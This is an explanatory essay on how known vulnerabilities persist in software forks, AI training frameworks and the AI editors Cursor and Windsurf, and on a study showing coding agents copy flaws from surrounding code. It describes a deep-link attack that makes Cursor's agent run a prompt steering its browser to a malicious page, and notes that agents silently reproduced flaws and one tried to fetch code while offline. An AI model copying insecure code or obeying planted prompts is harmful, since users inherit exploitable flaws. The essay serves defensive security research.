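For each of the 195 remaining pairs, one researcher read the description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, then looked for each changed passage in the fork. In 60 cases the fork had an equivalent fix. The other 135 were apparently still unpatched, so the precision (the share of flagged pairs that were correct) was 0.69.

Without the patch ID check, precision would have been 0.41. That figure is more relevant to the 1.76 million unpatched forks, because the large search didn't use patch IDs. Even 0.41 may be too high for them, since the researchers measured it after removing forks with missing files and flaws with unclear fixes.

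The 135 flaws are also concentrated in a few forks. One fork supplied 100 of the 195 audited pairs and another supplied 8, while the median was 2. Without those two forks, precision falls to 0.6, or about 52 correct pairs out of 87, so roughly 80 of the 135 flaws must be in those two forks. The researchers rightly say that this concentration makes little difference to precision. In the first version they audited no more than three flaws per fork, and 44 of 65 were correct, or 68%. But the total of 135 is a poor guide to the number of flaws in a typical popular fork.

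One summary of the study makes the labels look more accurate than this. *Software Heritage sponsor meeting* (Zacchiroli, 2026), slides by one of the researchers, reports that the team verified 152 cases and confirmed 135 vulnerabilities, which would be 89%. These numbers can't be compared, because 152 is the number of different flaws in the audit and 135 is a number of pairs.

### What the maintainers replied

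The researchers dropped 8 of the 135 pairs because the forks were marked as deprecated or not meant for use. They then notified the maintainers of the forks in the other 127 pairs and received 13 responses. Nine confirmed the vulnerability and four said the fork was not affected.

Nine confirmations out of thirteen replies is again 69%, but the two percentages measure different things. The audit checked whether a fix was missing, and the maintainers then judged whether the fork was vulnerable without it. If the maintainers who replied are typical, only about 48% of the 195 audited pairs (0.69 × 0.69) were real vulnerabilities. However, thirteen replies is a small sample, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the confirmation rate runs from about 42% to 87%, and maintainers who answer security reports may not be typical. The first version of the study had seven replies, of which only three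 were confirmations.

The maintainers of Sony's version of the Linux kernel for its Xperia phones responded fastest, fixing two flaws within days. They also pointed out a kind of false alarm that the method can't avoid on its own. Their fork contains code for x86 processors, which PCs use, but the phones have ARM processors, so a flaw in the x86 code doesn't affect them.

Most of the other replies came from less active projects. Their maintainers accepted that the fork was vulnerable but said they didn't have the resources to fix it.

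The study does not measure how long forks went without fixes, but the Sony case gives some idea. The two flaws have identifiers from 2021, and the archive copy dates from May 2024, so the fork had probably lacked the fixes for more than two years. Its maintainers needed only days to fix the flaws once they were reported. Nearly all of the delay therefore came from not noticing the flaws, and an automatic alert could have prevented most of it. An alert would help less in the projects that were short of people, where the delay is in porting the fix.

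Even within a single project, known flaws often go unpatched. Lefeuvre and colleagues cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues on 608 stable branches of 26 popular open-source projects. Stable branches are older versions that a project keeps available alongside its newest one. Tan and colleagues checked known flaws against these branches and found that 80% of the flaw-and-branch pairs had no patch. Many of the branches were officially stable, but nobody was actively maintaining them.

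### Why 2.2 million is not a count of exploitable forks

The 2.2 million figure covers every fork that has ever had a presumed vulnerable commit of its own. About 500,000 of those forks no longer had an unpatched branch when Software Heritage made the archive copy. Others may have added the fix since May 2024.

The label on the remaining 1.76 million means only that the algorithm found no known fix. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could reach or exploit the flawed code. A fork's developers may have removed the affected feature or fixed the flaw in their own way. OSV also sometimes records a flaw as present from a project's first commit when a developer introduced it later. A fork that split off before that later commit would get the vulnerable label without ever having had the flaw.

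Even a real flaw does no harm in a fork that nobody runs. Only 1,364 of the unpatched forks passed the popularity test, though stars are a rough measure of use because a company could be running a fork that has none.

More careful checks would be very slow at this scale, because the unpatched forks produce 53 million pairs to check. Using published speeds for six earlier tools, Lefeuvre and colleagues estimate that these tools would need between 2.4 and 30,000 years to check them all. Following the history is much faster, so it makes sense as a first pass for finding forks to examine.

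In January 2026 Zacchiroli called the results preliminary and asked Software Heritage's sponsors whether the archive should offer the labels through a public service. He also asked how to disclose so many possible flaws responsibly. A public list would help maintainers who don't follow upstream advisories, but attackers could use it to choose targets.

### What the method misses

The search covers only public code. If a company modifies an inference server and keeps its version private, the archive has no record of that fork. The company could still run the same algorithm on its own commit history.

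The method also depends on shared commits. SGLang's developers adapted a file from vLLM, but copying a file doesn't copy its commits, so marking vLLM's commits as vulnerable would not flag SGLang. The method would also miss a copy of a whole project uploaded as a new repository with a fresh history, or a flawed function rewritten in another language. Tools that compare the code itself can find some of these copies.

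Developers can also break the link by accident, because altering an old commit in Git changes the identifiers of all the commits that follow. This gap is probably small. In a separate study that Zacchiroli summarises, researchers found altered histories in 1.22 million of 111 million repositories, or about 1.1%.

The vulnerability records may leave a bigger gap, because the algorithm needs exact commits and can't use the many OSV entries that give only version numbers. Lefeuvre and colleagues couldn't estimate how many vulnerable forks they missed, since nobody has a complete list to compare with.

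The archive copy is also too old to cover much AI software. It dates from May 2024, and most of the AI infrastructure projects that Dong and colleagues collected began in 2025 or later. The results can't include the ShadowMQ flaws either, because the Software Heritage study excluded any flaw whose fixing commit was missing from the copy. Meta fixed Llama Stack in October 2024, and the other ShadowMQ flaws became public in 2025.

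A new search with current data could cover more of this software, but it would still have trouble with the flaw in vLLM because no single commit is clearly the fix.

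## LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift: the same flaw without copied code

The Software Heritage search follows shared commits, so it can't connect projects whose developers made the same mistake separately. This appears to have happened with LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift. Both frameworks are used for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, and let users start a training run from a web page. In mid-2025, researchers disclosed that each could run code hidden in a model file. Dong and colleagues use the two flaws as their main example of a vulnerability variant. They did not compare the projects' commit histories, but the code leading to the flaw differs enough that copying is unlikely.

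### LLaMA-Factory: from a web form to torch.load

Fine-tuning often leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. To continue from an earlier adapter, the user tells LLaMA-Factory where to find it, for example in a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OSV's *GHSA-xj56-p8mm-qmxj* (2025) traces how this location leads to the flaw, CVE-2025-53002:

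1. The user enters the adapter's location in the web interface.
2. The web interface passes the location to the training process.
3. If the user is training a reward model, LLaMA-Factory fetches a file named value_head.bin from that location.
4. LLaMA-Factory opens the file with torch.load, which runs any code hidden in it.

A reward model scores other models' answers, and the value head is the small extra layer that produces the score. Other kinds of training don't trigger the flaw.

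The weights_only setting makes torch.load restrict pickle, but LLaMA-Factory's developers had not turned it on. It was off by default in PyTorch versions before 2.6, and LLaMA-Factory accepted any version from 2.0, so the same copy of LLaMA-Factory could be vulnerable on one server and not on another.

An attacker with access to the web interface could enter the location of a malicious file. An attacker without access could publish a malicious adapter and wait for a user to choose it. The advisory calls the flaw critical, but its score of 8.3 is only "high". The score is based on an attacker who already has basic access, so it would understate the severity on a server that lets strangers use the web interface.

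NVD's *CVE-2025-53002 Detail* gives 26 June 2025 as the publication date and lists 0.9.4 as the fixed version. The previous release, 0.9.3, had fixed another unsafe use of torch.load. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1574* (2026), that one was in a script that converts models between formats, and two researchers had reported it in April 2025. The developers fixed the script but left the unsafe call in the value head code until the next release.

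### ms-swift: the same flaw behind a command

The ms-swift framework comes from ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site. Its web interface also accepts an adapter's location, but a separate program called "swift" loads the adapter. The interface writes the user's settings, including the location, into a command that starts swift, and passes the command to the operating system. Swift then reads the location from the command, finds the adapter and opens it with torch.load, again without the restriction.

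| | LLaMA-Factory | ms-swift |
|---|---|---|
| Where the location enters | Web interface | Web interface or another way of starting training |
| How it travels | As a parameter passed to the training code | As text in a command that starts a new program |
| What the attacker supplies | A value head file on Hugging Face | An adapter file on ModelScope |
| Unsafe step | torch.load without weights_only | torch.load without weights_only |
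| PyTorch versions that allow it | Below 2.6 | Below 2.6 |

Dong and colleagues show only the last four characters of the ms-swift advisory's identifier, 2cf3. The advisory is almost certainly OSV's *GHSA-r54c-2xmf-2cf3* (2025), which has the same ending, project and mechanism. (GHSA numbers are GitHub's identifiers for security advisories.) It came out on 31 July 2025, 35 days after the LLaMA-Factory CVE, with a medium score of 6.6. Wiz's *GHSA-r54c-2xmf-2cf3* credits the discovery to TencentAISec and lists versions before 3.7 as affected, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that 3.7 contains a fix.

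### Why simpler searches miss ms-swift

Searching ms-swift for text copied from LLaMA-Factory does not help find the flaw. The two vulnerable code paths share little more than their use of torch.load, which many safe programs also call.

Security tools often go beyond the code's text and build a call graph, a map of which functions call which. They then search it for a route from a source, where outside data enters, to a sink, a function that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input. In ms-swift, this route has a gap because no function in the web interface calls the model-loading code. The interface instead passes a text command to os.system, Python's function for running commands. To follow the route further, a tool would have to link the word "swift" in that command to another part of the same project, which the command starts.

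A maintainer can fix the flaw without solving this problem. Searching for torch.load would list every place where ms-swift loads a file this way, and the maintainer could add the restriction to all of them. That is probably quicker than working out which calls an attacker can reach. But someone looking for vulnerabilities across many projects does need to work this out, because otherwise the results would include many calls that only open trusted files.

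The launch step in ms-swift had a separate flaw, CVE-2025-41419. The interface joined the user's settings into one line of text, so a malicious setting could add its own command. The advisory on GitLab recommends passing the program's name and each setting as separate items. This would stop the added commands, but the launched program would still receive the adapter's location and load the file unsafely.

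### Patterns across 251 vulnerabilities

To find out whether pairs like this are common, Dong and colleagues collected 688 GitHub projects. All but 12 began in 2023 or later, and the team added older ones if they appeared in vulnerability reports. More than half (373) are for building AI agents, 149 are for serving models, and only 21 are general platforms or training frameworks.

For the vulnerabilities, they gathered 597 records published since January 2024 from public databases, company reports and the bug bounty site huntr. After removing duplicates they had 251 vulnerabilities, and 232 of these came with enough public detail to show what triggers the flaw. They grouped the 232 by the kind of flaw and the job of the code that contained it. These were the patterns that recurred most strongly across projects:

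| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a model server's memory or processing time | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Fetching a web address chosen by the attacker | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialization when loading a model | 9 | 5 |

The third pattern, server-side request forgery (SSRF), is dangerous because the server may be able to reach internal systems that the attacker can't.

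These counts support the claim that similar flaws turn up in several AI projects, but they don't show how likely a flaw in one project is to exist in another. All 251 vulnerabilities come from 18 projects, under 3% of those collected, and researchers have probably searched those 18 harder than the rest. The same researcher may also look for one type of flaw in project after project, which would make that type seem to recur more than others. Ordinary web software has access-control and request-forgery flaws too, so without a comparison group it is hard to say how much of the pattern is particular to AI.

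### What similar descriptions can show

If two projects do the same job, a flaw in one is a reason to check the other. Dong and colleagues tried to measure how similar seven training frameworks are, including LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift. They used a language model to turn each project's README, the description on its front page, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and a similarity score near 1 means two texts are very close in meaning.

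LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift scored 0.92, compared with a median of 0.88 for the other pairs. LLaMA-Factory was slightly closer to verl, another training framework, at 0.93. The scores mostly reflect that all seven projects describe themselves as training frameworks, and they barely separate one pair from another.

The team also checked the file and folder names in each framework for signs of 12 features, such as tests, container files and vLLM support. Five features appeared in six of the seven frameworks. A web interface appeared in only three. It matters most here because both disclosed attacks can start there, but a README score gives it no special weight.

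Neither measure can show whether a developer forgot to restrict torch.load, because two projects can have nearly identical descriptions and differ in that one setting. Dong and colleagues call the file-name features a proxy, not proof that two programs behave alike, and they did not test whether pairs with higher scores share more flaws. Similarity is useful for deciding which project to check first, but someone still has to read the code to confirm a flaw.

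### How InfraScope works

Dong and colleagues built InfraScope, a tool that uses language-model agents to do this reading. It takes one disclosed flaw as a reference and searches other projects for variants of it.

One agent models the known flaw from the public report and the vulnerable code. It records where the attacker's data enters, how it travels, which check is missing and what the attacker needs beforehand. In the LLaMA-Factory flaw, a user-supplied path reaches torch.load without the restriction. The agent also divides each target project into modules by function, such as "fine-tuning" or "web interface". CodeQL, a conventional analysis tool, maps the calls between modules.

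InfraScope ranks the target projects by a score that averages comparisons of their descriptions, purposes, intended users, modules and software dependencies. Within a project, a second agent starts with the modules that do the same job as the vulnerable code, then checks modules that directly call them or are called by them, and finally everything else. It keeps notes on the files it has read and the ideas it has rejected, because a language model can't process a whole project at once.

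In the verification stage, a third agent checks each candidate against the target's code to see whether an attacker can actually reach the dangerous function. If so, and if the software can be set up safely, the agent writes a test attack and runs it in an isolated container.

InfraScope gets past the gap in ms-swift by starting from how the flaw is triggered. An agent that reads the launch step can infer that the command starts a training program, then search that program's code for the adapter's location.

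Dong and colleagues credit InfraScope with finding the ms-swift flaw, but the version they evaluated ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out some months after the matching advisory. Either an earlier version of the tool found the flaw or the evaluated version rediscovered it.

### Results on 20 projects

The team tested InfraScope with 8 reference flaws and 20 target projects. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which received the same reference flaws. They also compared it with Vulnhalla, a tool from the security company CyberArk that runs CodeQL and filters the results with a language model. They then judged every candidate by hand.

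| Tool | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 0.774 | 0.348 | 52 million |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 0.391 | 0.362 | 384 million |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 0.385 | 0.145 | 15 million |

InfraScope reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real flaws. It found about as many real flaws as Claude Code, with far fewer false alarms for maintainers to check, and used less than a seventh of the tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes).

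Recall is the share of known flaws that a tool found. The researchers counted 69 flaws, so InfraScope's recall is 24/69. This total comes from a pool of candidates, not from a full audit of the 20 projects, so flaws that every tool missed don't lower any tool's recall. Dong and colleagues say that the pool merges the candidates from all the tools, but the three tools together reported at most 59 real flaws, even if no two found the same one. The paper doesn't explain where the at least ten others came from.

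Most of the 45 flaws that InfraScope missed were in files it never opened. The researchers limited it to three rounds of inspection per project. It missed the most flaws in GPT-SoVITS, a voice-cloning project with many similar entry points. With a higher limit, the tool reported the relevant GPT-SoVITS flaws after its eighth round, at about three times the cost.

The seven false alarms had a different cause. Often the dangerous operation could run, but the software was designed to allow it. For example, InfraScope flagged a notebook feature in Nvidia's IsaacSim that is intended to run code typed by the user. In other cases, only the server's operator could supply the suspicious file. A test attack can show that code runs, but not whether the person supplying it is supposed to be able to run it.

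The LLaMA-Factory flaw led to 12 findings in ms-swift, the model server BentoML and Nvidia's Megatron-Bridge, far more than any other of the eight references. A flaw in Nvidia's Megatron-LM led to five more, all in other Nvidia projects, and one reference led to none. Projects from one company may well share code, which the researchers' definition of a variant allows, so the 24 real flaws can't all be treated as independent repetitions.

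Dong and colleagues report more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including those found in a further study of OpenClaw, a popular project for running AI agents. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of the total, and four had CVE identifiers. So far, only the researchers have judged the rest to be vulnerabilities.

The OpenClaw study also counts flaws that only loosely resemble the reference as variants. The reference flaw let an attacker bypass a list of approved commands by hiding one command inside another. One of the three variants was a close match, also involving approved commands. Another was a failure to check permissions properly in Discord voice channels. The third let untrusted web pages send instructions to the Android app, and InfraScope found it only after the researchers corrected the tool's map of the project by hand. When variants differ this much from the reference flaw,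 it serves more as a source of ideas than as a pattern to match.

### Repetition inside one project

Some of the clearest variants are in the same project as the original flaw. LlamaIndex, which connects language models to stored documents, supports many databases through separate modules. Dong and colleagues found more than 17 cases of SQL injection in these modules. SQL injection lets an attacker slip database commands into ordinary input. Two of the cases already had CVEs, CVE-2025-1793 and CVE-2025-1750. They are in modules for different databases, but in both, the code for deleting a document puts the document's identifier straight into a database command.

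A developer who adds support for another database may look at an existing module to see how the project does it, and repeat its mistakes. Coding agents now write a lot of such code, and they work in much the same way, reading nearby files first.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether agents pick up flaws from those files. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the surrounding code. They tested only for spread within a repository, so the results don't show whether agents carry flaws from one project to another.

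### Two experiments with insecure neighbours

In one experiment, agents wrote 96 small web applications, covering 24 designs in each of four programming frameworks. Each application went into a project that already contained up to five finished ones. The new application didn't depend on these neighbours, so the agent could ignore them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of every neighbour, and also ran each task with no neighbours. They tested three models (GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) three times on each task, and counted an application as successful only if it passed every functional and security test.

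The success rate was an average of 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours than with no neighbours. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. The average drop is small, about 10 of the 288 applications each model wrote, and chance could explain the result for any single model. The finding is more believable because all three models moved in the same direction. Secure neighbours raised the success rate by an average of 4.4 points.

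The other experiment used real C and C++ code from FFmpeg, Ghostscript, libxml2, OpenSC and c-blosc2. The researchers removed code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw and asked the agent to rewrite it from a short description. The tasks came in 20 pairs. In one task of each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety check, and in the other task it did not. Each of five models (the earlier three plus Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) attempted every task five times. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer did so.

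Here the success rate averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure, with gaps ranging from 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. In one OpenSC task, it reused the logic of an existing function that did nearly the same job as the missing code, including the function's check on the length of a file path. When the researchers had removed that check, the new code lacked it too, and the test input crashed the program.

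The 3.4 figure compares having insecure neighbours with having none, while the 35.4 figure compares insecure code with secure code. The web applications showed a gap of 7.8 points on the second comparison, still much smaller than 35.4. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the agent needs the surrounding code, because it can write a separate web application without looking at the others but has to study a C project to fill in missing code.

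The larger figure also comes from conditions that favour copying. The researchers chose tasks where the project contained a close match for the missing code, and they edited the matches to be either all secure or all insecure. Real projects are usually more mixed, and many tasks have no close match. The result applies best to work like adding another database module to LlamaIndex.

Agents also copied fairly specific mistakes, rather than simply becoming careless in insecure surroundings. When the neighbouring applications had only types of flaw that could not occur in the new application, the effect was small and inconsistent.

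### Instructions and review

Developers often tell agents to follow a project's existing style. Sun and colleagues found that this instruction makes the problem worse. It doubled GLM 5.3's drop with insecure neighbouring code from 4.5 to 9 points. In the C and C++ tasks, it widened the gap for all five models, to between 39 and 55 points.

Telling the agent to be careful and not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap in the C and C++ tasks for every model. In the web applications, it returned Claude Opus 5 to its level without neighbours but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also benefited less from secure neighbours with this instruction than with the style instruction, which suggests that they relied less on all existing code instead of avoiding only the flawed parts.

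A general reminder to follow good security practice raised success rates in both experiments but did not close the gap between secure and insecure projects. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time in the secure C and C++ projects but 68% of the time in the insecure ones. Across all five models, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained with either the warning or the reminder.

The researchers then asked GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra whether some of the vulnerable C and C++ code each had written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its vulnerable attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

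The agents could often recognise a flaw they had just written, so a separate review step looks worthwhile. But the researchers asked only about code they already knew was vulnerable. They don't report how often the same question produces false alarms about safe code, or whether the agents would have repaired the flaws correctly.

When asked separately why they had written the code that way, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project with a similar flaw. Such explanations aren't reliable evidence by themselves, but here they are consistent with the experiment, in which only the surrounding code changed.

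Sun and colleagues warn that flaws could build up over time as agents copy code that earlier agents wrote. That is plausible, but they tested only one round of writing. They also cut off network access, so they could not observe whether agents would introduce flaws by downloading code. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download the project's original source code in half of its C and C++ attempts. With a connection, it might have found a repaired version, or copied a vulnerable one into the project without recording its source.

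## Cursor and Windsurf: why a fork can miss a browser patch

Many developers run coding agents inside an AI code editor. Two popular ones, Cursor and Windsurf, are forks of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's open-source editor. In 2025 OX Security, which sells security-testing software, reported that both contained an old copy of the Chromium browser with dozens of publicly known flaws. The flawed code came with VS Code, and the editors' makers had not written it or chosen to copy it.

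### A browser inside an editor

VS Code runs on Electron, a framework that lets developers write desktop programs much as they would write web pages. Electron does this by bundling Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, so anyone who ships a fork of VS Code also ships a browser.

A fix in Chromium therefore has to pass through several organisations. One example is CVE-2025-7656, a flaw in V8, the part of Chromium that runs JavaScript. A malicious web page could use it to corrupt the browser's memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-7656* (2025) gives it a score of 8.8 and a publication date of 15 July 2025. To protect someone who uses Cursor or Windsurf, these people must act in turn:

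1. Google's developers fix V8. They did so in Chrome 138.0.7204.157.
2. Electron's maintainers move to a Chromium version with the fix, or backport the fix to the older Chromium they already use. They then publish a new Electron release.
3. Microsoft's developers put that Electron release into VS Code, test it and publish a new version.
4. The developers of Cursor and Windsurf merge the new VS Code into their forks, or put the new Electron under their existing code. They also test and publish.
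5. The user installs the update and restarts the editor.

The flaw becomes public at the first step. Google may withhold the technical details until most Chrome users have the fix, according to its announcement, reproduced in GCVE's *Chrome* (2025). The details can therefore come out while people with Electron programs are still waiting for the fix. Google keeps details secret for longer if a flaw is in a third-party library that other projects haven't fixed yet. V8 is Google's own code, so that exception probably doesn't help Electron.

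The CVE record also lists only Google Chrome as affected. *External Control of Assumed-Immutable Web Parameter in atom-shell*, an entry in the security company Checkmarx's database, adds several Electron packages but not Cursor or Windsurf.

### What OX Security found

OX compared Cursor and Windsurf with VS Code after details of another Chromium flaw, CVE-2025-4609, came out in August 2025. Both forks used VS Code 1.99.3, while Microsoft had reached 1.103.2. Microsoft released VS Code roughly monthly at the time, so the forks were about four months behind. Their copies of Chromium were six major releases behind, whereas Microsoft kept the copy in VS Code up to date.

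NVD listed at least 80 flaws in the forks' Chromium version. Four were in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and Google had confirmed attacks using a fifth. OX didn't report any attacks on Cursor or Windsurf.

OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* describes an October test of whether one of the known flaws, CVE-2025-7656, still worked. The researchers prepared a malicious web page that triggered the flaw. In their demonstration, the victim clicks a deep link, which opens a desktop program and gives it something to do. The link makes Cursor run a prompt that tells its built-in browser to open the malicious page, and the page causes a crash.

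The researchers also checked that the old Chromium was the cause. The attack worked on old versions of VS Code and on the latest Cursor and Windsurf, but failed on the current VS Code. This is good evidence that three months after Google released the fix, VS Code users had it but Cursor and Windsurf users did not.

OX's other headline claims are less certain. It counted 94 CVEs published since Cursor's last Chromium update on 21 March 2025 and called them all exploitable, but it had tested only one. It also estimated that 1.8 million developers were at risk but didn't explain how it reached that number. The estimate covers everyone who uses either editor, and OX had no evidence that an attacker could compromise all of them.

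### The Chromium number doesn't show every fix

OX Security judged whether Cursor and Windsurf had a fix mainly by their Chromium version. Google fixed CVE-2025-4609 in Chromium 136.0.7103.113, and both editors had 132.0.6834.210, so OX concluded that they were vulnerable. That conclusion was wrong, or at least out of date within weeks.

However, Electron's maintainers had backported the fix. The release notes for Electron 34.5.7 list fixes for CVE-2025-4609 and CVE-2025-4664, the flaw that Google had confirmed attackers were using. The Chromium version number stayed at 132.0.6834.210.

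Bug reports on Cursor's forum often include version details, which show when Cursor got the backport. In *How does Cursor track with Visual Studio Code releases?*, a user of Cursor 1.1.3 from June 2025 reported Electron 34.5.1, which came before the backport. In *macOS 26 high cpu usage*, a user of Cursor 1.6.45 from 22 September reported Electron 34.5.8, which came after the backport and should include it. Both users had the same Chromium version number.

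If OX based its October count on the Chromium number too, the 94 flaws probably include these two, which Cursor's developers had already fixed. In that case, the true number for Cursor was somewhat lower. But OX's attack still worked on Electron 34.5.8, so that version lacked at least one fix.

The same problem continued in 2026. Cursor 2.6.11, released in March, shipped with Electron 39.6.0 and Chromium 142.0.7444.265. Electron 39.8.9 has the same Chromium version number but adds fixes for 27 named CVEs. As with the OpenSSL copies in Python packages, the upstream version number doesn't show which fixes have been backported. The Electron version is a better guide because Electron's release notes list the backported fixes.

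### Can an attacker reach the flaw?

A Chromium flaw is dangerous to Chrome users because they constantly open pages written by strangers. An editor uses Chromium mostly to display its own menus, panels and text, so an attacker first has to get malicious content into it. Many of the 94 flaws may also be in browser features that the editor never uses. OX itself cautioned that a browser vulnerability "might not be directly applicable to a desktop application".

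OX demonstrated an attack through a deep link and the built-in browser, which requires the victim to click the link. It also suggested, but didn't demonstrate, attacks through malicious extensions, malicious documentation and project description files that the editor displays as a preview.

OX also demonstrated only a crash. It argued that an attacker could develop the same memory corruption into a way to run code. This is plausible because the CVE record describes potential "heap corruption", meaning damage to the memory a program uses for its data. But such an attack takes more work and may need a second flaw, because Chromium runs each web page in a restricted process called a renderer, which limits what malicious code can do to the rest of the computer. CVE-2025-4609 lets an attacker who has already taken over the renderer escape this sandbox. Two flaws that each do limited damage can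 be serious when combined, so having many unpatched flaws is worse than a test of any single one suggests.

AI features make an editor's built-in browser easier for attackers to reach. In June 2026 Microsoft turned on VS Code's browser tools for agents by default (GitHub, 2026), letting agents open and navigate web pages. Cursor has its own browser, and Windsurf's agent can read web pages. An agent that looks up documentation may open pages its user has never seen. The editor is then about as exposed to hostile pages as an ordinary browser, so its makers need to patch it about as fast.

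### How the editors' makers replied

OX contacted both companies on 12 October 2025. Cursor replied that it considered "self-DOS to be out of scope". A denial-of-service (DoS) attack only makes software unavailable, and Cursor's point was that users who clicked the link would only crash their own editor. Windsurf had not replied when OX published its report.

Cursor's security team gave a fuller answer in a forum thread that an angry user had titled *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs* (2025). The team accepted that Cursor inherited known flaws from its old version of Chromium. It had found no way to attack Cursor without user action, and Cursor asks for approval before browser actions by default. The team promised fixes by the end of October and said it was considering faster updates.

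The approval step is an obstacle to an attacker, but it depends on the user recognising a bad page. The user who started the thread pointed out that many people now use Cursor without programming training. Another said their employer had banned Cursor over its response.

Windsurf's developers released an update first, although the company hadn't answered OX. They moved to VS Code 1.105.0 on 23 October 2025, according to the release notes (Devin, 2026; Windsurf was renamed Devin in June 2026). The update included Electron 37.6.0 and Chromium 138.0.7204.251, which is newer than the Chromium version that fixed CVE-2025-7656. Windsurf users got the fix 100 days after the flaw became public and 11 days after OX wrote to the company.

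A version of Cursor built on 20 October still used Chromium 132. It is unclear whether Cursor's developers met their deadline. Komodo Research's *Patch the Browser you Code in* (2025) notes that the changelog for Cursor 2.0, released on 29 October, mentioned no browser upgrade, and that users were still posting older version numbers. Later in the forum thread, a user reported that the newest version of Cursor used Chromium 138.0.7204.251.

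### Why the upgrade was hard

Cursor's developers knew their base was old without hearing it from OX. Around September 2025, gabrielws asked for an update schedule in *Cursor Still on VSCode 1.99.3*, and staff answered that they reviewed new VS Code versions periodically and had no fixed timeline. Most of the delay seems to have come after they noticed, in moving a heavily modified editor to a new base.

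A developer who adds an AI panel to VS Code has to change files that Microsoft's developers also keep changing, so each merge can create conflicts that the developer has to resolve by hand. Kilo Code's *Security Blindspots in Closed Source Forks* (2025) argues that fixes become harder to merge as a fork diverges from its upstream. Kilo Code competes with Cursor, but the argument holds for any fork. Some of VS Code's newer features also don't carry over to forks, because they rely on Microsoft's own services. Cursor staff told RyotaMurakami, in *Are there any plans to upgrade Cursor's VSCode version in the future?*, that not all of these are available to other editors.

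Electron also changes its interfaces. On macOS, for example, Electron 42 switched to a newer notification system that works only if the developer has signed the application. An upgrade made only for the security fixes could therefore disable notifications in a program that relied on the old behaviour.

Even a merge without conflicts can cause trouble. Twelve days after Windsurf's October update, its developers released fixes for slowness that the new VS Code base had caused. The same release fixed a bug that froze the editor when a user opened the terminal, though the release notes don't link that bug to the upgrade. Cursor's developers once upgraded straight to Electron 42 and had to revert because of bugs in Electron itself. Staff explained in the forum thread *Request* (2026) that they now use the same Electron version as VS Code, so that Microsoft finds such problems first. This makes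 Cursor more stable, but its users also have to wait for Microsoft's testing as well as Cursor's.

Cursor's later releases show that an editor can update Chromium without moving to a newer version of VS Code, although OX believed that the editors' old VS Code versions prevented this. The version details in *Setting missing after update to 2.6.11* list VS Code 1.105.1 with Electron 39.6.0, whereas Windsurf had VS Code 1.105.0 with Electron 37.6.0. Cursor's developers had kept the old editor code and updated Electron, which contains Chromium. This approach requires checking that the old code works with the new Electron, but it avoids merging months of editor changes.

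Updating Electron alone doesn't solve every problem with an old base. In November 2024, Microsoft fixed CVE-2024-49050, which let an attacker run code through VS Code's Python extension. Kilo Code reports that Cursor users still had a vulnerable version of the extension in May 2025. The likely reason, according to a user in *Outdated VSCode Extensions May Contain Known CVEs*, is that the fixed version required a newer VS Code than Cursor had, so Cursor users couldn't install it.

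### How far behind the editors were in 2026

Both editors caught up considerably in 2026, but not steadily. The table compares each editor's VS Code version with Microsoft's newest.

| Date in 2026 | Editor | Its VS Code version | Newest VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Windsurf | 1.108 | At least 1.108 |
| 3 March | Cursor | 1.105 | At least 1.108 |
| Mid-July | Cursor | 1.128 | 1.128 |
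| 29 July | Windsurf | 1.126 | 1.130 or 1.131 |
| 13 October | Cursor | 1.128 | About 1.141 |
| 8 November | Windsurf | 1.141 | 1.145 |

The version numbers make the gaps in the second half of the year look larger than they were, because Microsoft sped up its releases. It published five versions in July alone (GitHub, 2026) and a new version every week from 21 October to 25 November (Visual Studio Code, 2026). Four versions now take about a month, compared with about four months in 2025.

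Windsurf's lag was fairly constant. Its February update came 48 days after Microsoft released the version it used, which was on 8 January according to Visual Studio Code's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* (2026). The July and November updates were each about a month behind. Windsurf's developers also updated Electron separately. On 23 October they released a version with that month's Electron security fixes, and on 12 November, four days after a full update, they updated Electron again for more Chromium fixes.

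Cursor updated its VS Code base in larger jumps. It stayed on version 1.105 until at least March, then reached 1.128 in mid-July, before 1.129 was out. It was still on 1.128 on 13 October, when a user complained that upstream had reached 1.134. Upstream was probably already at 1.141, counting back one week per version from 1.143 on 21 October, so Cursor's base was about three months old. Staff later confirmed that the base still had not changed and gave no timetable for updating it.

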